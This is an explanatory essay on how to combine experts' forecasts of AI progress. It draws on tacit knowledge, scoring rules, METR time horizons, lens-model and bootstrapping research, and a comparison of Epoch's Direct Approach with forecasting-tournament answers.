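# Pooling unstated expert judgement versus explicit elicitation in forecasting AI progress

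## What does it mean to pool judgements without stated weights?

Pooling expert judgement means combining several experts' opinions into one forecast. Governments, companies and researchers do this when data alone do not settle a question, such as how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will progress. Many experts hold firm views on that question but cannot fully explain their reasons. An analyst can combine those views as they stand, or first have the experts spell out how they reached them and later check their forecasts against events. Forecasting researchers disagree about how much of that extra work is worth doing.

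Suppose an analyst asks five AI researchers whether any system will solve a particular benchmark, a fixed set of test problems that developers use to compare their systems, within a year. All five expect that one will. Their reasons include recent scores, a new training method, something a colleague showed them, and the kinds of problems the best models still can't solve, but none of them can say how much each reason counted. When pressed for probabilities, they give 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 90%. The average is 75%, but nobody knows how much each reason contributed to it.

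### Knowing without being able to tell

Discussions of such judgements usually start with Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "There are things that we know but cannot tell." (The better-known version, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from his later book *The Tacit Dimension*.) A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how, and may even have a wrong idea of how. On Polanyi's account, she attends to the ride as a whole while relying on many small muscular acts that she knows only through their combined effect. He calls her knowledge of the ride focal and her knowledge of the muscular acts subsidiary. If she turns her full attention to her muscles, she rides worse.

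Polanyi extended this from skills to judgement. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until she learns to apply it at the bedside. There she learns to recognise a pattern whose features she can only partly list. He thought that scientists' hunches may also rest largely on clues they cannot fully state. A researcher who looks over a year of model releases and feels that models will soon beat a benchmark is plausibly doing something similar. If so, her view is a tacit judgement, meaning one whose grounds the expert cannot or does not state. The definition includes grounds the expert does not state because an employee of an AI company may know exactly which unreleased result persuaded her but have signed an agreement not to discuss it.

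Polanyi gives an example of how tacit knowing can go wrong. In a room built with a skewed shape, a small boy in one corner looks taller than a grown man in the other. The viewer has seen thousands of ordinary rooms and remembers hardly any of them, yet their "joint weight" makes her see this room as ordinary too. Learning about the trick usually doesn't dispel the illusion, though tapping the walls with a stick eventually can. If tacit judgement works this way, its quality probably depends on how closely the current case matches the cases that formed it, and introspection won't reveal how close that match is.

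Polanyi thought that people could make tacit knowledge less tacit by switching attention to the particulars, as motion studies do for manual skills, and that this deepens understanding if they put the particulars back together afterwards. But he denied that anyone could make it fully explicit, since applying a rule always takes some further judgement. This is a weaker argument than it may look against elicitation, the use of a set procedure for getting experts to state their beliefs as numbers, because the analyst needs only enough of a researcher's reasoning to tell good forecasts from bad ones.

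### Two kinds of weight

"Weight" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. Evidence weights are how much each piece of evidence counts in one expert's judgement. Pool weights are how much each expert counts in the combined forecast. When the analyst averaged the five researchers' numbers, she used explicit pool weights of one fifth each, but the researchers' evidence weights remained unstated.

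Unstated weights still shape the result. Suppose that only two things matter, the curve of recent scores and the failures that users keep reporting. Everyone draws the same probability from each, and each researcher's forecast is a weighted mean of the two. Four researchers put 90% of their weight on the curve and the fifth puts 20% on it. The plain average then puts (4 × 0.9 + 0.2) / 5 = 76% of its weight on the curve, a figure that nobody in the group chose or could report. If the curve is misleading, say because the test problems leaked into the training data, four of the five forecasts go wrong together. The analyst therefore has something closer to two independent opinions than five.

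Every pool uses some pool weights, even if the analyst picked equal ones without thinking about it. Pooling "without stated weights" therefore nearly always means pooling without stated *evidence* weights.

### How much can an expert make explicit?

An analyst can pool judgements only if she can observe some output from each one. The least demanding output is a choice or a ranking, as when a researcher says yes to "within a year" or says that one benchmark will be solved before another. The analyst can also use behaviour. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat the capital spending of large technology firms as an implicit forecast of AI progress. They caution that a firm may spend because it fears falling behind a rival, not because it has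 concluded that the technology is near.

A yes-or-no answer hides how confident each expert is. A researcher who thinks an outcome is 60% likely and one who thinks it is 90% likely both answer yes, so five researchers can look unanimous when their average is only 75%. Asking for a probability fixes this, but a single number for the whole question is still an overall judgement and doesn't show the reasons behind it. If the analyst also collects reasons, she may notice that four people cite the same chart, although the reasons people give are not necessarily the ones that moved them.

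The analyst can go further and ask for a decomposed forecast, which gives the probabilities behind the answer. One researcher might give a 90% chance that a much stronger model comes out within the year, an 80% chance that such a model solves the benchmark, and a 10% chance that an existing model solves it if no stronger one appears. The probability that the benchmark is solved is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%, and anyone who thinks the 80% is too high can say so. Finally, the analyst can record the probability and score it once the outcome is known.

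Scoring a forecast is a separate demand from making its reasoning explicit. A researcher can give a bare 80% with no reasons, and an analyst can score it in a year. Another researcher can break a forecast into a dozen parts, each with its own probability, for a question that nobody will be able to settle before 2050. Polanyi's case bears on whether the reasoning should be made explicit. It doesn't justify leaving the forecast untested, since one can see whether a cyclist stays upright without asking her how she does it.

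### Calibration and scoring

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen, so when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) reports an early check on 85 rain forecasts. It rained more often when the stated chance was higher, so the forecasts carried information, but it rained only half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more.

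Forecasts need to be informative as well as calibrated. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) therefore define the goal as the sharpest (most concentrated) forecasts that are still calibrated.

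A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a single number. It is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting her true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Two strictly proper rules dominate in practice. For a yes/no question the Brier score is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and higher is better. (The direction is mere convention. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work sets things up so that smaller scores are better.)

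For a 70% forecast, the Brier score is 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. The logarithmic score is ln 0.7 = −0.357 in the first case and ln 0.3 = −1.204 in the second. Other forecasts give a sense of scale:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
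| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.357 | −1.204 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞ |

Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the figures (to 0.18 and 0.98 for the 70% forecast) and gives a scale from 0 to 2. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

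Why is honesty the best policy under the Brier score? Let q be what the researcher believes and p what she reports. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q. If she believes 70% and reports 70%, she expects a penalty of 0.21. If she reports 90% instead, she expects 0.25, the same as if she had reported 50%. Other rules that look just as fair can encourage exaggeration. If her reward were the probability she gave to what happened, and she believed 70%, she would expect 0.58 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from reporting 100%.

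The proof assumes that she cares only about her score, which may not be true of someone whose employer sells AI. It is also about averages, so one 70% forecast that scores 0.49 shows almost nothing about the person who made it. A useful record requires many questions with known answers.

### What forecasters of AI progress are trying to predict

AI progress does not supply many such questions. A trend in AI capability is usually a series of benchmark scores, a series of dates at which systems passed some milestone, or a series of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a set success rate. The measure comes from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do them and times the successful attempts.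 It runs each AI agent on every task six times. Then it fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, roughly

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task and b sets how steeply success drops. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The tasks behind this number are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking, and the human times are for people new to the project. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the system can work unattended for two hours or do whatever a person does in two hours, though people often read it that way. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so the system does not have an even chance on each two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at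 about a third and was erratic on the rest.

Such a series is harder to extend than it looks, because there is only one history to learn from and its slope changes. Sarma and colleagues cite a doubling of the horizon about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives four months. Over one year the first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and the second by 8. A METR review of internal data at the AI company Anthropic also suggests faster progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR found that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times and acknowledged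 that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Two researchers who know all this can still extend the trend quite differently.

The tests change as well. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, was hard in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% against roughly 90% for human experts. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and later models were so close together in the high 80s that the test hardly separated them. Time-horizon measurements have had a similar problem. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, changed or dropped flawed ones, and re-estimated 14 models. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged set nearly saturated, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Newsroom America, the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities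 are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful.

Human task time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time is equally hard for an AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam makes a broader objection, using data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that the real research tasks AI can finish are far shorter than the charts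 suggest. This objection doesn't affect a forecast of the next METR figure, but it could invalidate a forecast about real work based on the same chart.

Many of the questions people most want answered have no outcome yet. Sarma and colleagues report that the median estimate in a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 there would be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. Nobody can compute a Brier score for either forecast yet. The five researchers' benchmark question will have an answer within a year, if they agree on what counts as solving it, and an analyst could build up a record from questions like that. But Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones.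 They also see no empirical basis for deciding how much to trust AI researchers, who know the field, relative to superforecasters, who were selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. An analyst who pools the two groups' HLMI forecasts therefore has to set the weights by judgement too.

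## Do experts know how they weigh evidence?

An analyst can learn how the five researchers weigh their evidence by asking them or by inferring the weights from their forecasts. Psychologists have tried both methods with doctors, students and other judges, and the two often give different weights. The same research suggests that the exact weights often matter less for accuracy than whether the expert applies them consistently, so this difference may not be a good reason to distrust overall judgements.

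### Inferring weights from judgements

The standard way to infer the weights is policy capturing, where an expert's "policy" is her rule for combining evidence. The analyst chooses a few cues, meaning pieces of information that the expert might use, and describes many cases by those cues. The expert judges every case. The analyst then fits a regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce the judgements:

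Y_s = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + b_kX_k + e_s

Y_s is the expert's judgement, the X's are the cues, the b's are her inferred evidence weights, and e_s is the part of her judgement that the weighted sum doesn't reproduce. The b's can be compared only if the cues are on a common scale.

Asking experts which cues they use helps with the first step, but they may not know. Armstrong (2001) points out in *Judgmental Bootstrapping* that an interviewer may believe she judges candidates on their skills when their height, looks and accent also sway her. The analyst should therefore include cues that nobody mentioned but that might matter, while keeping the list short, because these regressions can seldom handle more than about five. In a 1917 case that Armstrong describes, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. A model of a typical expert matched the ratings closely but had little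 relation to the actual yield. The experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear.

In a hypothetical example, an expert reads descriptions of eight AI systems. Each has low or high training compute (the computation used to train it), a low or high benchmark score, and a short or long time horizon. She predicts what percentage of the tasks on a new test each system will complete, and the analyst later learns the results.

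| System | Compute | Benchmark | Horizon | Her prediction | Regression's version of it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | low | short | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| B | high | low | short | 25 | 26 | 14 |
| C | low | high | short | 55 | 58 | 40 |
| D | high | high | short | 79 | 66 | 50 |
| E | low | low | long | 55 | 34 | 50 |
| F | high | low | long | 31 | 42 | 60 |
| G | low | high | long | 65 | 74 | 54 |
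| H | high | high | long | 81 | 82 | 96 |

If the analyst codes low or short as −1 and high or long as +1, the regression gives

prediction = 50 + 4 × compute + 20 × benchmark + 8 × horizon.

A high benchmark score adds 40 points to her prediction, a long horizon adds 16, and high compute adds 8. Her inferred weights are therefore 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%.

She doesn't follow this formula exactly. Between systems A and B, more compute raises her prediction from 9 to 25. Between E and F, it lowers her prediction from 55 to 31. Maybe her attention slipped. Or maybe she thinks that something is wrong with a system that scores badly despite a lot of compute. The regression can't tell these explanations apart. (Eight cases are also too few for real use. Armstrong's rough advice is at least 20 invented cases or more than 100 real ones.)

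### Comparing the judgements with the outcomes

To find out whether her departures from the formula carry any information, the analyst needs the results. She runs a second regression, this time of the results on the cues, and compares it with the first. Psychologists call this the lens model, after Egon Brunswik's idea that people see the thing they are judging only through the cues. The lens model equation splits the expert's accuracy into parts:

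r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

- r_a, or achievement, is the correlation between her judgements and the outcomes. A value of 1 means that they line up perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.
- R_e is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes.
- R_s is how well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces her judgements, so it measures how consistently she applies her own rule.
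- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums, so it measures how well her weights match the best ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained.

In the example, the results depend most on the time horizon, while the expert relies most on the benchmark score, so G is 0.83. R_e is 0.86 and R_s is 0.90. C is zero, so her odd treatment of systems E and F added nothing to her achievement, which is 0.83 × 0.86 × 0.90 = 0.64.

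C is the closest this research comes to measuring tacit knowledge. It is positive when the expert picks up something valid that a weighted sum of the cues misses, such as a combination of cues that signals trouble. But C also includes knowledge of cues that the expert could easily have named and the analyst left out. And if an expert weighs the listed cues well without knowing how she does it, that skill counts towards G instead, so a low C doesn't mean that she could have explained her judgements.

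The equation also leaves out calibration. An expert whose predictions average 20 points too high would have the same r_a if every prediction were 20 points lower, because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the predictions.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model results for 259 judgement tasks (249 in the 2008 journal version) from 78 papers. On average, achievement was 0.55, G was 0.81, R_s was 0.80, R_e was 0.79 and C was only 0.05. Experts had a higher C than novices, 0.17 compared with 0.03, so they may well have had some knowledge that the regressions missed. The equation multiplies C by a number well below one, though, so with the experts' average values a C of 0.17 adds only about 0.06 to achievement.

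### Can experts report their own weights?

The weights people say they use often match poorly with the weights inferred from their judgements. The usual reference is Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review, *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*. In studies that compared stated and inferred weights, people overstated their reliance on minor cues and understated their reliance on the one or two that drove most of their judgements. The expert in the example would probably report a weight above 12.5% for compute.

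This could mean that people don't know their own policies, or that they know them but can't turn them into numbers. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, tested the second possibility by showing people several sets of inferred weights and asking which was their own. People could often recognise their own policy among other people's, even though earlier studies had found people bad at stating their own. That fits Polanyi's account of knowledge that people have but can't put into words.

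Recognition is an easier test, however, because someone who knows only that she cares most about benchmark scores could pick out her own policy if nobody else's gave them the most weight. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, researchers asked 32 British family doctors to find their own prescribing policies among those of other doctors. The doctors were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had inferred from their decisions by regression. If the stated weights reflected the doctors' self-knowledge more faithfully than the regression did, we would expect the stated policies to be easier for them to recognise.

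The regression is also an imperfect record of how an expert weighs evidence. If compute and benchmark scores nearly always rise together, it can't separate their effects on the expert's judgement, and it may give most of the weight to the wrong one. Some of the mismatch between stated and inferred weights probably comes from errors in the regression.

How an analyst asks experts for their weights may not matter much. Armstrong describes an experiment by Cook and Stewart (1975) that compared seven methods, including dividing 100 points among the cues and comparing the cues in pairs. All seven reproduced the experts' decisions about equally well.

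The best-known method based on pairs is the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. The expert says how many times more important one item is than another, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose the expert in the example says that the benchmark score is twice as important as the horizon and three times as important as compute, and that the horizon and compute are equally important. With three cues, the analyst can get the weights from the geometric mean of each cue's comparisons (counting 1 for the comparison with itself):

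benchmark: (1 × 2 × 3)^(1/3) = 1.82
horizon: (1/2 × 1 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.79
compute: (1/3 × 1 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.69

Rescaled to sum to one, these are 55%, 24% and 21%. (For larger sets, the standard method takes the weights from the principal eigenvector of the table of comparisons. With three items the two calculations agree.)

Her answers are slightly inconsistent, because if the horizon and compute are equally important, the benchmark score can't be twice as important as one and three times as important as the other. Saaty's consistency ratio compares this inconsistency with that of random answers. Hers is about 0.02, well below his usual limit of 0.1. But the ratio only measures whether her answers agree with each other, not whether she uses those weights or whether they predict anything.

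She overstated the weight she gives compute, at 21% against an inferred 12.5%, but the error has little effect. A formula with her stated weights correlates 0.89 with her own predictions, and the regression's formula correlates 0.90, so an analyst who only wants to reproduce her forecasts could use either.

### Does giving reasons change the judgement?

People also get their reasons wrong. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. Shoppers favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by nearly four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all of them denied that it had affected their choice when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory of why people choose things, much as an outside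 observer would.

Critics thought Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had gone too far in claiming that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. Smith and Miller (1978) pointed out that many of the effects showed up only when researchers compared groups of people, so no single participant could have noticed them. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people working on a task can report what they are attending to, but that explanations given afterwards are much less reliable. Later work supports at least part of the original claim. When Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, most failed to notice, and many explained why they had "chosen" it.

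Asking for reasons might change the judgement itself, which would be worse for an analyst. Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Ratings from students who only tasted the jams correlated 0.55 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler argued that people focus on whatever is easy to put into words and then adjust their opinion to fit.

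Tasting jam is very different from forecasting, and one can reasonably ask why the trained tasters' ratings should count as correct. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) studied a closer case by asking self-described basketball experts to predict upcoming games. Those who analysed their reasons before predicting picked fewer winners. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons hurt performance on an intuitive task but helped on an analytical one. Forecasting AI progress seems to involve both kinds of task. Extending a trend is a calculation that probably benefits from being written down, while a researcher's sense that current models are missing something may be lost when they try to explain it. The analyst can easily guard against this by recording the forecast first and asking for the reasons afterwards.

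### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

Once the analyst has inferred an expert's weights, she can use the formula to make the next prediction. Researchers call this judgmental bootstrapping (it is unrelated to the statistical technique of the same name). The formula can be more accurate than the expert, which is surprising because it is only a simplified version of what the expert already does. In a well-known early test, Goldberg (1970) built models of clinicians who were diagnosing mental patients. According to Armstrong, the models built from 123 cases were more accurate than 79% of the clinicians.

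The explanation is that the formula never has an off day. In the lens model equation, replacing the expert with her formula sets R_s to 1 and removes the term with C. The formula's accuracy is then G·R_e, and it beats the expert whenever

G·R_e·(1 − R_s) > C·√((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²)).

The left side is the accuracy she loses through inconsistency, and the right side is the accuracy she gains from her extra knowledge. In the example, C is zero, so the formula must be more accurate than she is. It uses her wrong weights but applies them consistently, and its predictions correlate 0.71 with the results, compared with 0.64 for hers.

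*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) concluded that such models improve judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Karelaia and Hogarth's averages, 0.64 for the models and 0.55 for the judges, are consistent with this. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excluded studies that gave people feedback, because judges outside the laboratory seldom get any. The models did better than the judges in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07.

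The case is weaker for experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann found an average gain of 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10. Putting Karelaia and Hogarth's averages for experts into the inequality gives nearly the same answer. Inconsistency lowers the experts' accuracy by about 0.086 and their extra knowledge adds about 0.064, so the formula is ahead by only 0.02. The gain was zero in four weather forecasting tasks. Clinicians who estimated patients' IQ from inkblot tests were clearly more accurate than their models in one study but slightly less accurate in another.

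These figures may also be too high or too low. Karelaia and Hogarth note that such a model can only really be tested on new cases, and most of their estimates come from the cases used to build it. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticizes earlier reviews for not correcting for measurement error and similar problems. When Kaufmann and Wittmann made such corrections, the average gain rose from 0.07 to 0.23, though on a smaller set of studies that isn't directly comparable. It is hard to conclude more than that a model of an expert is usually about as good as the expert and sometimes better.

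### Do the weights matter at all?

The analyst often doesn't need the expert's weights. Dawes and Corrigan (1974) found that formulas with random positive weights, applied the same way to every case, matched or beat human judges on average in five settings. Equal weights usually did better still. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that if the analyst picks sensible cues and knows which direction each one points, changing the weights has little effect on the predictions. In the example, equal weights correlate 0.79 with the results, better than the expert (0.64), her model (0.71) and her stated weights (0.73). The best possible weights reach 0.86, but an analyst would need the results to find them.

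Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested this on 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had scored each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel had a computer combine the same seven scores with random weights. In one version it drew a single set of weights for all candidates, and in the other it drew new weights for each candidate. They repeated both 10,000 times and compared the results with supervisors' later ratings of job performance:

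| Correlation with later job performance | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Psychologists' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Same random weights for all (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

All 10,000 sets of fixed random weights beat the psychologists in both samples from Company B, and 77% of them did at Company A. At Company A, the psychologists always beat the procedure that changed the weights for each candidate, but at Company B their ratings were hardly better than that procedure's average.

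This is embarrassing for the psychologists, but the evidence against them is limited. They had produced the seven scores themselves, so the formulas replaced only the last step of their work. Each sample also combined ratings from 23 to 30 psychologists, and differences between them can look like inconsistency even if each one was consistent. Yu and Kuncel calculated the best weights from the same candidates they used to test those weights, which makes the bottom row look better than it would with new candidates.

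If inconsistency is the main problem, pooling can fix much of it without anyone stating a weight. Suppose five experts all share the policy of the expert in the example and are as inconsistent as she is, but make their errors on different systems. The average of their predictions correlates 0.69 with the results, close to the formula's 0.71. Unlike the formula, the average also keeps any valid knowledge that the experts share but the regression misses. But pooling can't fix the excessive weight that all five put on the benchmark score. The four researchers in the previous section who relied on the same curve had the same problem.

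### Would this work for forecasts of AI progress?

Most of this evidence comes from problems that seem quite different from forecasting AI progress. A clinician or a loan officer sees hundreds of similar but separate cases, whereas forecasters of AI progress have one history, in which each new system builds on earlier ones. None of the 52 tasks in Kaufmann and Wittmann's analysis is about technological progress, and Armstrong notes that researchers studying bootstrapping in forecasting had mostly avoided time-series data.

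Newer systems tend to have more compute, higher scores and longer horizons all at once, so a regression on real systems would also struggle to separate the weight an expert gives each cue. The meaning of a cue can also change over time. MMLU scores became less useful for comparing the best models once those models bunched together. An expert who stopped giving weight to the scores at that point would look inconsistent in the regression, even though she was responding to a real change in what they measured.

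An analyst could avoid some of this by describing, say, 30 imaginary cases with different recent scores, rates of improvement and reported failures, and asking each researcher for the probability that some system solves the benchmark within a year. The cases have to be believable, though. A system with enormous compute, a very low score and a week-long time horizon would help separate the effects of the cues, but researchers wouldn't know what to think about it, so their answers might not show how they judge real systems.

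The outcomes are harder to invent. For an imaginary case there is no result, and for a question like the arrival of HLMI there won't be one for years. The analyst can still estimate R_s and the weights, but not G, R_e or C. She would know how an expert weighs the evidence and how steadily, without knowing whether those are good weights. (Explicit models of AI timelines have the same difficulty, since somebody has to choose their weights and assumptions too.)

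Equal weights don't help the expert forecast a date for HLMI either. They work when the cues are well chosen and the task is to predict which of several cases will turn out better. A date depends on how far a given change in compute, benchmark scores or time horizons moves the forecast, which equal weights don't specify.

An expert may also know something that makes the usual cues irrelevant. Psychologists call this a "broken-leg" cue, after Paul Meehl's example of a man whose habits suggest he will go to the cinema tonight, but who has just broken his leg. Similarly, a researcher who learns that the test questions leaked into a model's training data should ignore the score, however much weight she normally gives it. Yu and Kuncel accept that such cases exist, but warn that they are rare by definition and that people think they have found one far too often. They may be more common in AI,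 because the tests and training methods keep changing. I expect this to favour the experts over a formula fitted to their past judgements, but the lens model research doesn't settle the question.

Policy capturing probably has a more modest use here, to show how much the experts rely on the same evidence. If four of the five researchers' answers to the 30 imaginary cases depend almost entirely on the curve of recent scores, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The analyst can learn this even if none of the researchers could have told her.

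## Is an overall judgement better than one built from parts?

An expert who can't say how she weighs her evidence can usually answer smaller questions, such as how much companies will spend on training AI next year. An analyst can combine her answers into a decomposed forecast and compare it with her overall judgement. If her beliefs are consistent, the two should roughly agree. On AI timelines, the two have sometimes differed so much that it is hard to see how the same people could believe both.

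### The Direct Approach comparison

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament on catastrophic risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some questions asked how much developers would spend on the largest AI training runs and how quickly training would become more efficient. FRI and Rose Hadshar later put the answers into the Direct Approach, a model that the research institute Epoch released in May 2023. It estimates the arrival date of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. The model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts' inputs. But when a survey after the tournament asked for the probability directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75% and the median expert said 16%.

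The model is difficult enough that another research group, Convergence Analysis, wrote its own explanation of it. It starts from how well language models predict text. Their errors shrink in a regular way as developers use bigger models and more data, and in 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula to the pattern:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error per token (a word or piece of a word), N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because the next word a person writes is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants.

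The gap L − E also shows how easily a perfect judge could tell human writing from the system's. Each token of human text adds L − E, on average, to the log odds that a human wrote the text. A judge who starts at even odds is 90% sure once the total reaches ln 9, or about 2.2. If the gap is 0.001, that takes about 2,200 tokens, or a few pages. Epoch assumes that a system can do scientific work once its text stays convincing for the length of a scientific paper, because bad science would let the judge identify the text as the system's.

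With DeepMind's constants, shrinking the gap to a tenth of its size takes about three million times as much compute, so Epoch has to assume that the formula holds far beyond the range where anyone has tested it.

The rest of the model forecasts when somebody will be able to afford such a training run. It multiplies spending by the amount of computation a dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms. The tournament supplied the first three rows of this table:

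| | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly gain in efficiency | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Model's median year | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
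| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Direct answer for 2070 | none | 3.75% | 16% |

Most of the other inputs, including the compute requirement, were still Epoch's. The tournament included a question about the price of computing, but not in a form that the model could use. The ranges aren't quite comparable, because Epoch's are 80% intervals and the tournament's run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th, but the differences are still large. If the growth rates held for ten years, spending and efficiency together would multiply effective compute by about 280 at the top of the superforecasters' ranges and by about 2,400 at the bottom of Epoch's.

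### Why the two answers differ

The superforecasters may know something that the model leaves out. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous record. A system could write excellent scientific papers without causing that much growth, because factories take years to build and regulators take years to approve drugs. In a separate exercise in 2023, superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. The two groups may not have been the same people, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but the 40% figure suggests that superforecasters think very capable AI is much more likely than explosive growth.

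The forecasters may also not have noticed what their own forecasts imply. The tournament closed in October 2022, seven months before Epoch released the model, so nobody could have checked an overall answer against it. Some evidence suggests that they didn't work out their overall answers very carefully. During the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of 15% growth by 2100 was 2.75%, yet in the later survey they gave 3.75% for 2070. Unless they changed their minds, these answers are inconsistent, because the probability by 2100 can't be lower than the probability by 2070.

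Or they may reject this way of forecasting. Suppose a superforecaster accepts the 53% chance of 15% growth if the model is right, and thinks such growth is impossible if it is wrong. Her overall answer of 3.75% then implies a 7% chance that the model is right (0.0375 / 0.53). The same calculation for an expert gives 25%. Group medians needn't be as consistent as one person's beliefs, so this is only a rough guide. Given how far the model extrapolates, 7% is pessimistic but defensible.

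To help separate these explanations, an analyst could also ask how likely a system trained with the required compute is to do a scientist's work, and how likely such a system is to bring 15% growth. A low answer to the first question would mean the forecaster rejects the model, and a low answer to the second would mean she expects something to hold back growth. If both answers were high, she probably hadn't worked out what she believed.

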